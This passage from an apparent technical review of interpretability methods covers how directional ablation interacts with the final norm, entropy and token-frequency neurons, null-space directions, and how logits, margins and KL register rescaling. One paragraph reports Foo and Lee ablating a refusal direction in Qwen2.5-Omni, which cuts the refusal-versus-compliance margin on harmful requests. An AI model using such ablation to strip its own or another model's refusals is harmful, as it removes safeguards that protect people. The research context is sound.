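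The usual comparison, $m' - m$, can have the opposite sign from the norm-restored comparison, $\rho m' - m$. With $m = 1$, $m' = 0.9$ and $\rho = 1.25$, the raw ablation lowers the margin by 0.1, but the restored ablation raises it by 0.125. A claim that removing a direction made the model less sure of its answer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the hidden-state length.

Consider the post-norm state $x = (3, 4, 12)$, which has length 13, and an output head with rows A = (1, 0.5, 0), B = (0.2, 0.9, 0) and C = (0, 0.6, 0). The margin in this table is always A's logit minus B's:

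| Axis removed | Arm | Logits of A, B, C | Top token | Margin | Probability of A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intact | 5.00, 4.20, 2.40 | A | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 1 | Scale-only | 4.87, 4.09, 2.34 | A | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 1 | Ablated | 2.00, 3.60, 2.40 | B | −1.60 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 1 | Ablated and restored | 2.06, 3.70, 2.47 | B | −1.64 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Scale-only | 1.92, 1.62, 0.92 | A | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
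| 3 | Ablated | 5.00, 4.20, 2.40 | A | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Ablated and restored | 13.00, 10.92, 6.24 | A | 2.08 | 0.89 | 0.36 |

Axis 1 has a cosine of 3/13 (about 0.23) with the state, so removing it shortens the state by less than 3%. The scale-only control hardly changes the output. Removing axis 1 moves A from first place to last, whether or not the norm is restored, so the output head depended on this component when it ranked A first.

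Axis 3 has a cosine of 12/13, about 0.92, with the hidden state, so removing it takes away most of the state's length. But every token's row in the output head has a zero in the third position, so the footprint is zero and the raw ablation doesn't change the logits. Restoring the norm then multiplies the other two coordinates by 2.6. This raises the margin from 0.80 to 2.08 and the probability of A from 0.66 to 0.89, even though the output head gives the removed component no weight.

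The rise to 0.89 is not evidence that the output head reads axis 3. But if the state came from an RMSNorm with uniform gains, removing the component before the norm would also raise the probability to 0.89. In that case the component does lower the model's confidence, because the norm fixes the state's total length and a larger component on axis 3 leaves less for the other coordinates. Some neurons in trained models lower confidence this way.

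The scale-only effect shouldn't be subtracted from the ablation's effect. For axis 3, shrinking the whole state lowers the probability of A from 0.66 to 0.48, while the raw ablation leaves it at 0.66. Subtracting one change from the other would credit axis 3 with an effect of 18 percentage points. The subtraction would make sense only if the raw ablation included a separate loss from shortening the state. With a linear output head it doesn't, because the raw change in the logits is exactly the component times the footprint.

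The scale-only control works better as a benchmark. When the direction's footprint is nearly proportional to the logits, removing the direction shrinks them all by about the same factor, much as shrinking the state would. If an ablation lowers the probability as much as the scale-only control does and doesn't change the token ranking, the researcher has found a change in confidence but no evidence that the direction favours one token over another.

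### Experiments at earlier layers

The main experiments on length and direction edit middle or late layers, where length affects the output through later updates. In most current models, each block normalises its own input, so multiplying a middle-layer state $h$ by $a$ doesn't change the update $\Delta$ that the next block adds. But the sum becomes $ah + \Delta$ instead of $h + \Delta$, so the update has less relative weight if $a$ is above 1 and more if it is below. This changes the direction of later states. After the last block there are no more updates, so changing the length before the final norm has no effect on the output.

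*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests whether a component's size or its share of the hidden state better predicts the effect of removing it. The paper ablates features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states into directions from a large dictionary. It removes one feature at a time, measures how far the output distribution moves, and checks whether this movement correlates better with the dot product of state and feature (size) or with their cosine (share).

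In Qwen3-8B, the cosine was a better predictor than the dot product for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. Across the deep layers of the RMSNorm models, it was better for 70–90% of features. The test favored the dot product, whose size equals the distance the ablation moves the state. The trend towards the cosine fits the last-layer formula for a pre-norm ablation, which depends on $\kappa$ and not on the state's length.

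### Length and direction at equal distance

The scale-only control gives the state the same length as the ablation does, but doesn't move it as far. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the ablation moves the state by 10% of its length, while the scale-only control moves it by only 0.5%. If the ablation has a larger effect, the larger move alone could explain it.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, match the distance instead. They perturbed layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with LayerNorm, at every token position. One perturbation lengthened or shortened each state $h$ by a distance $\delta$. The other kept its length and rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction, through the angle

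$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right),$$

which moves the state by the same distance. The states at these layers had lengths of about 15 to 25.

They first measured the loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, on 281 sentences from Wikipedia articles. The unperturbed model's loss was 4.107.

| Distance $\delta$ | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed | Ratio |
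|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Changing the direction did more damage at every distance, but the gap narrowed as both perturbations approached the point where the predictions were useless.

The result was reversed on a test of grammar. The test used 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and the model succeeded on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The intact model succeeded on 89.5% of pairs. At $\delta = 5$, accuracy fell to 69.1% when the length changed but only to 87.9% when the direction changed. At $\delta = 10$, it fell to 56.0% when the length changed and 77.1% when the direction changed.

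Vardhan and Teja suggest that the length of a state encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure. They found a correlation of 0.142 between length and depth, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. They also ran the model with changed lengths but restored the unperturbed LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15. This recovered 29.9% of the added loss, compared with 13.7% when they had changed the direction instead. The repair experiment measured loss rather than grammar, so the grammar result still has no good explanation.

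The distances also didn't stay equal in later layers. At $\delta = 5$, the rotated states were 123.8 away from their original values by the final layer, and the rescaled states were 38.9 away. Part of the difference in loss therefore comes from later blocks enlarging the change from rotation more than the change from rescaling.

Other models gave mixed results. At $\delta = 2$, rotation raised the loss 56.8 times as much as rescaling in Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B, which also has LayerNorm. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which has RMSNorm, rescaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation. Vardhan and Teja think the type of norm is the likely reason, but the evidence comes from one model that also differs from Pythia in other ways. Both norms discard the length of their input, so that property can't explain the difference. A fixed $\delta$ is also a larger relative change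 in models with shorter states.

The grammar result could not arise in the same way in a last-layer test. Changing the state's length before the final norm has no effect. After the norm, if there is no output bias, shrinking the state can't make "runs" score higher than "run" at any single position where it scored lower before. But the grammar test adds up log-probabilities over a whole sentence, so changes in confidence at several positions could still affect which of two sentences scores higher.

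### When keeping the length makes things worse

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied steering, which means pushing a model's hidden states towards a direction to change its behaviour. They worked with seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, always at a layer three quarters of the way through the model, and used four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and two kinds of sentiment.

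They first trained probes on the full hidden states, on the same states scaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Scaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every combination of model and dataset. For sentiment in short film reviews, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on the full states and 92.4% on the scaled ones. Probes trained only on the lengths scored between 45% and 58% across the combinations, where guessing would give about 50%.

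Length was therefore almost useless for reading these properties, but it still affected the output. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each state until its cosine with the steering direction reached a target $\gamma$, and then multiplied the result by a factor $\beta$. Setting $\beta = 1$ keeps the original length. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and divided it by the unsteered model's perplexity:

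| Target cosine $\gamma$ | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 1.0$ | $\beta = 1.1$ | $\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

In all 70 runs at the strongest setting, making the state 20% longer gave a lower perplexity than keeping its length. The scores for the intended behaviour differed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the values of $\beta$. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has too little room left for the other information the model needs. Even with the improvement, predictions were still very poor, with a perplexity 83.5 times the normal level.

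This family of edits includes ablation as a special case. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the rotation removes the component and keeps the length, which is a restored ablation. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta = \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, it gives the raw ablation. The closest target to $\gamma = 0$ that they tested was $\gamma = 0.1$, where the choice of $\beta$ made almost no difference. Their evidence against keeping the length comes from strong pushes towards a direction, so it is weak evidence against keeping the length when removing one.

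They also compared ordinary steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the direction to each state, with a version that then restores the state's length. The two had similar effects on behaviour and perplexity, so restoring the length did not reliably protect the model even at these earlier layers. If the $\beta$ experiment were run at the last layer before the norm, all four columns would be identical. After the norm, without an output bias, $\beta$ would act only as a temperature.

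Foo and Lee's results come from middle layers too. In the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni, they measured a margin between words that typically open a refusal and words that open a compliant answer. A restored ablation at layer 16 lowered this margin by 7.10 on kinds of harmful requests they had not used to find the direction. At layer 8, the drop was only 0.10. Their main comparisons are with an unedited pass and with random directions. Without a raw ablation or a scale-only condition, we can't tell how much of the 7.10 drop came from the removal and how much from the stretching that follows it.

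The stretching also complicates reversing the edit. Foo and Lee recorded the component at the last prompt position, ablated it and then added it back, which recovered 95.0% of the lost margin on average. Adding the component back doesn't reproduce the original state, because the rest of the state is still stretched by $\rho$. This may explain some of the missing 5%. Another possible cause is that they also added the last position's component at every other position, where the original value would have been different. At the last layer, dividing the stretched state by $\rho$ before adding the component back recovers the original state exactly.

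## Directions that change confidence more than token choice

A model can use a direction to change the scale of its logits, and so its confidence. Some trained models contain neurons that affect the output mainly through the state's length, and the models make better predictions because of them. Showing this kind of use takes more evidence than showing that a direction favours one token over another. Ablating any direction along which the state has a component before the final norm causes the norm to scale up the remaining logits, so the resulting gain in confidence may be an artefact of the method.

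### Directions the output head barely reads

The singular value decomposition $W_U = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives $d$ perpendicular directions in hidden-state space, the columns of $V$, each with a singular value. If $v$ is one of these directions and $\sigma$ is its singular value, then $\|W_U v\| = \sigma$. Moving the hidden state one unit along $v$ therefore changes the logits by a vector of length $\sigma$, so a direction with a singular value near zero barely changes any logit.

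Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, computed this decomposition for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 coordinates and whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. They first folded the final norm's gains into the output head, so their directions belong to the pre-norm state. The singular values drop sharply to almost zero near index 755. The dozen or so directions after the drop form an effective null space, meaning that the output head maps them to almost zero. This surprised Stolfo and colleagues because the output has far more dimensions than the state, so the head doesn't need to have a null space.

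A component in the null space still counts towards the state's length. Split a pre-norm state into a null-space part $n$ and a perpendicular remainder $r$. For an RMSNorm and a head without a bias, and with the null space treated as exact,

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U G r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + \|n\|^2}} = \frac{z_r}{T}, \qquad T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\|n\|^2}{\|r\|^2}},$$

where $z_r$ is the vector of logits that $r$ alone would give. The null-space part acts as a temperature. If it is as long as the remainder, $T$ is 1.41. Suppose $r$ alone gives the logits of the four-token example. With the null-space part added, the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.70 to 0.60 and the order of the tokens stays the same. Ablating the null-space part reverses this.

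Stolfo and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off part of the network's activity, helps create the null space. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The singular values were generally lower with dropout, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, but it suggests that the size of the null space depends on training.

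### Entropy neurons

A neuron is one entry in the inner list of numbers that a feed-forward network computes. When its activation is $a$, it adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is its vector of output weights. Katz and Belinkov, and later Gurnee and colleagues, noticed neurons in GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but little apparent effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because increasing their activations changed the output's entropy more than increasing other neurons' activations did.

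To find such neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine between $w_{\text{out}}$ and each token's row of $W_U$, then the variance of these cosines across the vocabulary. A neuron that moves every logit by nearly the same amount has a low variance and can't change the probabilities much directly. They looked for neurons with low variance and large weights. Training penalises large weights, so weights that stay large probably do something useful. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) describes the selection as the six neurons with the lowest variance.

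The next experiment tested whether these neurons act through the final norm. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation $a$ by its average $\bar a$ over a sample of text, which changes the pre-norm state to

$$h' = h + (\bar a - a)\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

The experiment used mean ablation and measured the absolute change in loss twice, once with a live norm to get the neuron's total effect and once with a frozen norm to get its direct effect. The averages came from 25,600 tokens of web text.

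The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons the total effect was much larger, and the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of it. The entropy neurons' output weights also lay almost entirely in the effective null space. In an experiment on 4,000 tokens, ablating some last-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the top token.

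The share of the effect that passes through the norm varies between models. Stolfo and colleagues estimated it as one minus the ratio of direct to total effect. For the entropy neurons, it was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. These figures are rough because both effects are averages of absolute changes, so the direct effect isn't strictly a part of the total. It can even exceed the total if rescaling partly cancels a neuron's direct effect on the loss.

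Mean ablation of a neuron also differs from directional ablation along $w_{\text{out}}$. Mean ablation removes only the neuron's deviation from its average and leaves whatever other parts of the model have written along that direction. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the neurons, but less direct evidence about the effect of setting the hidden state's whole component along $w_{\text{out}}$ to zero.

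### Confidence that depends on the context

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small shows that these effects are more than a by-product of the norm. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average, the model did slightly better on tokens it had already predicted correctly, but its loss rose sharply on some confident mistakes. In one text, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron's high activation at that position reduced the loss.

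The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where a model can become very confident by copying what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron during the second copy, which cut the output entropy by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%.

They also traced part of the neuron's activation to earlier attention heads that detect repetition. Redirecting one of those heads to the first token of the text, where it has nothing useful to copy, significantly lowered the neuron's activation. Redirecting two others at the same time brought the activation close to its level during the first copy. The length this neuron adds to the state therefore depends on something the model has computed about the text, and that added length reduces the loss from overconfident errors. This is good evidence that GPT-2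 Small uses the neuron through its effect on the state's scale.

### Models without LayerNorm

If this explanation is right, an entropy neuron should stop working when the divisor can't respond to the state. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by replacing LayerNorm's variable divisor with a constant in all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced it one norm at a time and briefly trained the model after each replacement. The entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, were inactive in the resulting models.

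With a constant divisor, a vector in an exact null space can't affect the output, so the result mostly confirms the algebra. It also shows that the neurons did not gain a new direct effect during the extra training.

Removing the variable divisor raised the loss on held-out web text only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.07 compared with models that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm. Longer training didn't close the gap. GPT-2 can therefore learn to predict almost as well without controlling confidence through the norm. The original models may still use the norm this way, since further training could have replaced a mechanism they relied on.

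In one large exception, GPT-2 XL's average loss on an unfiltered sample of The Pile, a mixed collection of text, rose from 2.44 to 130.22, while the median barely changed. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. The problem disappeared when they excluded sequences containing tokens absent from the training text, such as control characters. Unfamiliar tokens are therefore at least part of the cause, and the increase can't be attributed to the missing entropy neurons alone.

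The same experiments show that freezing the norm can give misleading results for ordinary components too. Baroni and colleagues subtracted each attention head's output from GPT-2 Small's final state and measured the change in the correct token's logit, first with the norm live and then with it frozen. The two measurements differed by 49% of the average live effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The difference was 58% in a model that kept LayerNorm but had the extra training. It was necessarily zero in the model without LayerNorm, because the divisor is constant.

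### Token-frequency neurons

Some neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues call token-frequency neurons, change confidence by directly raising or lowering the logits of common tokens relative to rare ones. When a language model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move closer to the token frequencies in its training text. A neuron can produce this shift by adding to each logit an amount proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

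Let $f_i$ be the frequency of token $i$. Adding $\alpha \ln f_i$ to its logit gives

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\, f_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j\, f_j^{\alpha}}.$$

The frequency shift multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on how common the token is, so unlike a temperature change, it can change the tokens' order. In the four-token example, "Lyon" has a logit 3 higher than "the". If "the" is 1,000 times as common and $\alpha = 0.5$, the shift raises "the" by 3.45 relative to "Lyon", which puts "the" ahead. Freezing the norm would leave this effect in place.

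To find these neurons in Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues again compared two versions of each ablation. In the second version, they let the divisor change but adjusted the ablated logits to restore their original component along the vector of log frequencies. This correction substantially reduced the change in loss for five selected neurons. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, the log-frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest examples.

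One of the Pythia-410M neurons lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This still brings the predictions closer to overall token frequencies because, according to Stolfo and colleagues, the model on average favours common tokens even more than their frequency would justify.

Entropy alone can't distinguish entropy neurons from token-frequency neurons. Entropy neurons also move the predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies, because a flatter distribution is usually closer to those frequencies. In GPT-2 Small, they changed this distance much more than token-frequency neurons did. Researchers can tell the two kinds apart by freezing the divisor or holding the log-frequency component fixed, and seeing which intervention removes the effect.

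### Length changes when researchers remove attention heads

Scale can also hide a token-specific effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when they remove the output of one attention head. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final norm's divisors before and after the removal, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

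where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's own contribution, measured with the original divisor. The ratio $S/S'$ plays the same part as $\tau$ in directional ablation. The formula also holds for the margin between two tokens if $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's contribution to that margin.

Suppose the margin is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.05. With a frozen norm, the margin falls by 0.5. With a live norm, rescaling adds 0.5 and removing the head subtracts 0.525, so the margin falls by only 0.025. A researcher who saw only the live result would conclude that the head hardly mattered for the choice between these tokens. Directional ablation before the norm can hide an effect in the same way.

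Removing a head doesn't always shorten the state. If its output is $c$, then

$$\|h - c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,h \cdot c + \|c\|^2,$$

so the state gets shorter only if $h \cdot c$ is greater than $\|c\|^2/2$. Directional ablation always meets this condition because it subtracts the state's own component, for which $h \cdot c = \|c\|^2$. A head's output can point partly against the rest of the state, and then removing it makes the state longer.

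In practice, the heads that contribute most to the right answer tend to agree with the rest of the state. Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on a million tokens and kept the 2% on which it contributed most to the correct token. They replaced its output in three ways:

| Replacement for the head's output | Share of these tokens on which the divisor fell |
|---|---|
| The head's output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
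| The head's average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Replacing another last-layer head's output with zero raised the correct token's logit on some tokens, even though the head had been contributing positively to that logit. Pythia-160M runs each layer's attention and feed-forward network in parallel, so no later component could have compensated for the removal, and only the final norm could have caused the increase.

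Across models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda warn against treating this number as precise. They used only the tokens where each head contributed most, and limited the fraction on each token to between 0 and 100% because some were extreme. They regard the rescaling as a side effect of how ablation changes the state's length, and recommend either freezing the norm or avoiding zero ablation. For these heads, unlike the entropy neurons, nothing suggests that the model relies on the length change itself.

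Freezing the norm can also rule out rescaling as the explanation for another finding. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They removed three heads that help produce the name and ranked the remaining 141 by how much the effect of removing each one grew. The ranking separated eight known backup heads from the others with an AUROC of 0.941.

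Removing the three heads also changed the divisors in the model's norms, which could have made other heads look more important. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations with every divisor fixed at its intact value. The AUROC rose to 0.983, or to 0.978 when they also fixed the means that LayerNorm subtracts. The backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling accounted for only about a fifth of it. To check the code, they replayed the recorded values without removing anything and recovered the original logits to within 0.001.

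### Encoding entropy without controlling it

A direction can track the model's confidence without setting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, grouped hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of entropy, so the states carried readable information about that entropy.

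They then steered the model towards each of 20 averages at layers 4 to 20. The target entropies covered a range of 0.93 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). If these directions had controlled the output, the output entropy should have moved by about as much as the target. It moved by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 in ordinary web text, and the slopes of output entropy against target entropy were 0.011 and 0.035.

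Steering towards averages grouped by surprise had a much larger effect. Surprise means how unlikely the latest input token was under the model's previous prediction. Moving the states towards high surprise raised the output entropy by roughly as much as the target changed. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the surprise experiment steered layers 0 to 39 at a lower strength. Still, this result makes it less likely that the entropy result was flat only because steering early layers can't change this model's confidence.

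The experiment doesn't show what the same directions would do after the last of the model's 80 layers. Layers after the edit may compute confidence from other information and ignore the edited component. At the last layer, the final state fully determines the output distribution and therefore its entropy, so it would be unsurprising if a probe could read entropy there. The probe might read a pattern that accompanies high entropy or the null-space component that produces it. Ablating the direction once with the norm recomputed and once with it held at its original value could distinguish these cases.

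### Use through scale and use through content

For a directional ablation before the norm, the two kinds of effect separate exactly if the head has no bias and the norm no offset. Let $m$ be the intact margin between two tokens and $m_F$ the margin after ablation with a frozen norm. The live margin is $\tau m_F$, so the total change is

$$\tau m_F - m = (m_F - m) + (\tau - 1)\,m_F.$$

The first term is the direct effect, which comes from the direction's token-specific content. The second comes from rescaling the margin that remains after removal. Rescaling can't change the ranking, so any change in ranking is evidence that the model uses the direction's token-specific content. If the direction lies in the null space, the first term is close to zero for every pair of tokens, and only the change in confidence remains.

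That change in confidence alone is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. Any other direction with the same cosine to the state would give the same $\tau$. A null-space component that never varied would act as a fixed temperature, and removing it would sharpen every prediction even though it carried no information about the text. The evidence that GPT-2 Small uses neuron 2378 is stronger because the neuron's activation varies with repetition, earlier heads help set it, and the variation limits the loss from confident mistakes.

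As the axis-3 example showed, a raw ablation after the norm can't detect whether the model uses a direction through its effect on the norm's scale. A researcher who suspects this should edit the state before the norm and then recompute the norm on the edited state.

A direction that changes confidence supports a different claim about a property than one that changes token choice. Suppose ablating a truth direction makes the model more confident but leaves the token ranking and the frozen-norm margins almost unchanged. If the component also varies with truth in new texts, the result supports the claim that the model adjusts its confidence according to truth, but not the claim that the direction helps it choose "True" over "False".

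## What each output measurement registers

Whether an ablation seems to change the model's confidence, its choice of token or nothing at all depends partly on the measurement. Rank and top-k identity cannot register a change of scale. Log-probability and entropy do register it, but they can move in the same way when the content changes. Many researchers also report the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the ablated prediction $p'$ lies from the intact prediction $p$:

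$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p'_i}.$$

It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

### Three changes to the logits

Let $\delta_i$ be the change in token $i$'s logit. If $\delta_i$ is the same for every token, the edit added a constant to the logits. If every new logit is $a$ times the old one, with $a > 0$, the edit rescaled the logits. Any other change is token-specific. Most ablations combine a rescaling with a token-specific change.

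In the table, $p_a$ is the prediction after multiplying every logit by $a$, and $\bar z_a$ and $\text{Var}_a(z)$ are the mean and variance of the original logits under $p_a$. The table leaves out soft caps.

| Measurement | Same constant added to every logit | Every logit multiplied by $a > 0$ | Token-specific change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of token $t$ | No change | Changes at the rate $z_t - \bar z_a$ | Changes by $\delta_t - \ln \sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}$ |
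| Rank of token $t$ | No change | No change | Changes only if another token crosses $t$ |
| Margin of token $i$ over $j$ | No change | Multiplied by $a$ | Changes by $\delta_i - \delta_j$ |
| Entropy | No change | Changes at the rate $-a\,\text{Var}_a(z)$ | Can rise, fall or stay the same |
| Top-k identity | No change | No change | Changes only if a token crosses the boundary between ranks $k$ and $k+1$ |
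| KL divergence from the intact prediction | Zero | Positive, unless $a = 1$ or all logits are equal | Positive |

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of a classifier's logits that never changes the top prediction. Any other linear adjustment changes the top token for some set of logits, but a few hundred test prompts may not produce such logits. An unchanged top token on those prompts therefore doesn't prove that an edit only rescaled the logits.

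### Log-probability

After rescaling, the log-probability of token $t$ is

$$\ln p_a(t) = a z_t - \ln \sum_j e^{a z_j}.$$

Differentiating the sum with respect to $a$ gives $\sum_j z_j e^{a z_j} / \sum_j e^{a z_j}$, which is the mean logit under $p_a$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{da}\ln p_a(t) = z_t - \bar z_a.$$

The top token's logit is never below the probability-weighted mean, so scaling the logits up raises its log-probability and scaling them down lowers it. For other tokens, the effect can go either way. In the four-token example, the mean logit is 3.59, so as the scale $a$ increases from 1, the log-probability initially changes at a rate of +0.41 for "Paris" (logit 4) and −0.59 for "Lyon" (logit 3). Scaling the logits down raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.26 to a peak of 0.31 at $a = 0.45$. Scaling them down further lowers it towards 0.25, the value for four equally likely tokens.

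If "Lyon" were the correct continuation, a loss of scale alone would look like an improvement. The same rescaling can therefore raise or lower the average log-probability of the actual next token, depending on how often the model assigns high probability to a wrong token.

A token's log-probability also depends on every other token's logit. In the earlier post-norm ablation, for example, "Lyon" gained probability only because the logit of "Paris" fell. A change in one token's log-probability therefore doesn't show which token's logit the direction affects.

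Log-probability hardly changes when a token's probability is already close to 1. If the top token's probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, its log-probability rises by only 0.0009, while its logit rises by 2.3 relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Probability is similarly insensitive near zero, where a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 is barely visible on a chart even though the log-probability drops by 2.3.

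This is one reason interpretability researchers often report logits as well. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that logits can reveal a part of the model that suppresses an answer, even when the answer's probability is close to zero with or without that part. Logits also help separate a change specific to the tokens of interest from a change across the whole vocabulary. The choice of measurement can change a conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The last token of a fact's subject looked more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

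### Margin and the flip condition

The margin avoids the dependence on the rest of the vocabulary, because the sum in the softmax cancels:

$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j.$$

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", in which the earlier answer makes "Tokyo" more likely at the end. They removed attention heads and measured the logit of the correct answer ("Beijing") minus the logit of the distractor ("Tokyo"). They argue that this logit difference is less noisy than a difference in probabilities, because removing heads can shift probability to unrelated tokens.

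The difference between two tokens' logits cancels changes common to both, which reduces noise but also hides a shift toward other tokens. Suppose the logits of "Beijing", "Tokyo" and "the" change from 6, 5 and 2 to 4, 1 and 7. The margin of "Beijing" over "Tokyo" grows from 1 to 3, but the model's top token is now "the". When measuring the margin between two chosen tokens, it is therefore also necessary to check whether either is still the top token.

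A margin also depends on scale. When Zheng and Shi removed the 80 heads ranked highest by a search across many kinds of relation, the margin rose on average by 1.46 times the amount by which the distractor had lowered it. If removing the heads also shortened the final state, normalization would have widened any positive margin, so part of the rise beyond full recovery could be a change of scale.

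For a directional ablation, the margin gives the exact condition for a new top token. Let $t$ be the original top token, and remove a fraction $s_0$ of the component after the norm. The margin over rival $j$ then falls by $s_0\,(x \cdot u)(f_t - f_j)$, where $f_t$ and $f_j$ are the two tokens' footprint entries. If this amount is positive, the rival draws level at

$$s_0 = \frac{z_t - z_j}{(x \cdot u)(f_t - f_j)}.$$

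Removal can bring a rival token level with the top token only if it reduces the top token's lead over that rival. The rival's threshold is the fraction of the component that must be removed to bring the two level. Full removal changes the top token exactly when at least one rival has a threshold below 1, and a threshold of exactly 1 gives a tie. If the direction is removed before the norm, the same condition holds with the pre-norm component and footprint, provided there is no bias or offset.

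The first token to overtake the top token need not be the original runner-up. Removing the direction can never put the runner-up ahead if both tokens have the same footprint entry, but it can put a much lower-ranked token ahead if the direction was lowering that token's logit relative to the top token's. Guda makes the general point in a LessWrong post that whether a token wins depends on whether its logit is higher than every other token's, not on how far the state extends along that token's row of the output head.

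The three-token example, with the state (3, 4, 12), shows how the flip develops. The component on axis 1 is 3, and the footprint entries of A, B and C are 1, 0.2 and 0. A leads B by 0.8, so B draws level at $0.8/(3 \times 0.8)$, or one third:

| Fraction of axis 1 removed | Logits of A, B, C | Top token | A's margin over its strongest rival | Winner's margin over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
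| 0 | 5.0, 4.2, 2.4 | A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 4.0, 4.0, 2.4 | A and B tied | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 3.0, 3.8, 2.4 | B | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.0, 3.6, 2.4 | B | −1.6 | 1.2 |

The last two columns track different margins. The original top token's margin falls steadily and turns negative at the flip. The current top token's margin falls to zero and then grows again. With two thirds of the component removed, the gap between the top two logits is exactly what it was at the start, although a different token now ranks first. After full removal, the gap is larger than at the start. Software that subtracts the second-highest logit from the highest reports the current top token's margin, so a researcher who averages it over many texts can mistake flips for stability or even for added confidence. To follow the original top token's margin, the code has to store that token's identity from the intact run and,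 after the edit, compare its logit with the highest logit among the other tokens.

### What a margin drop attributes to a direction

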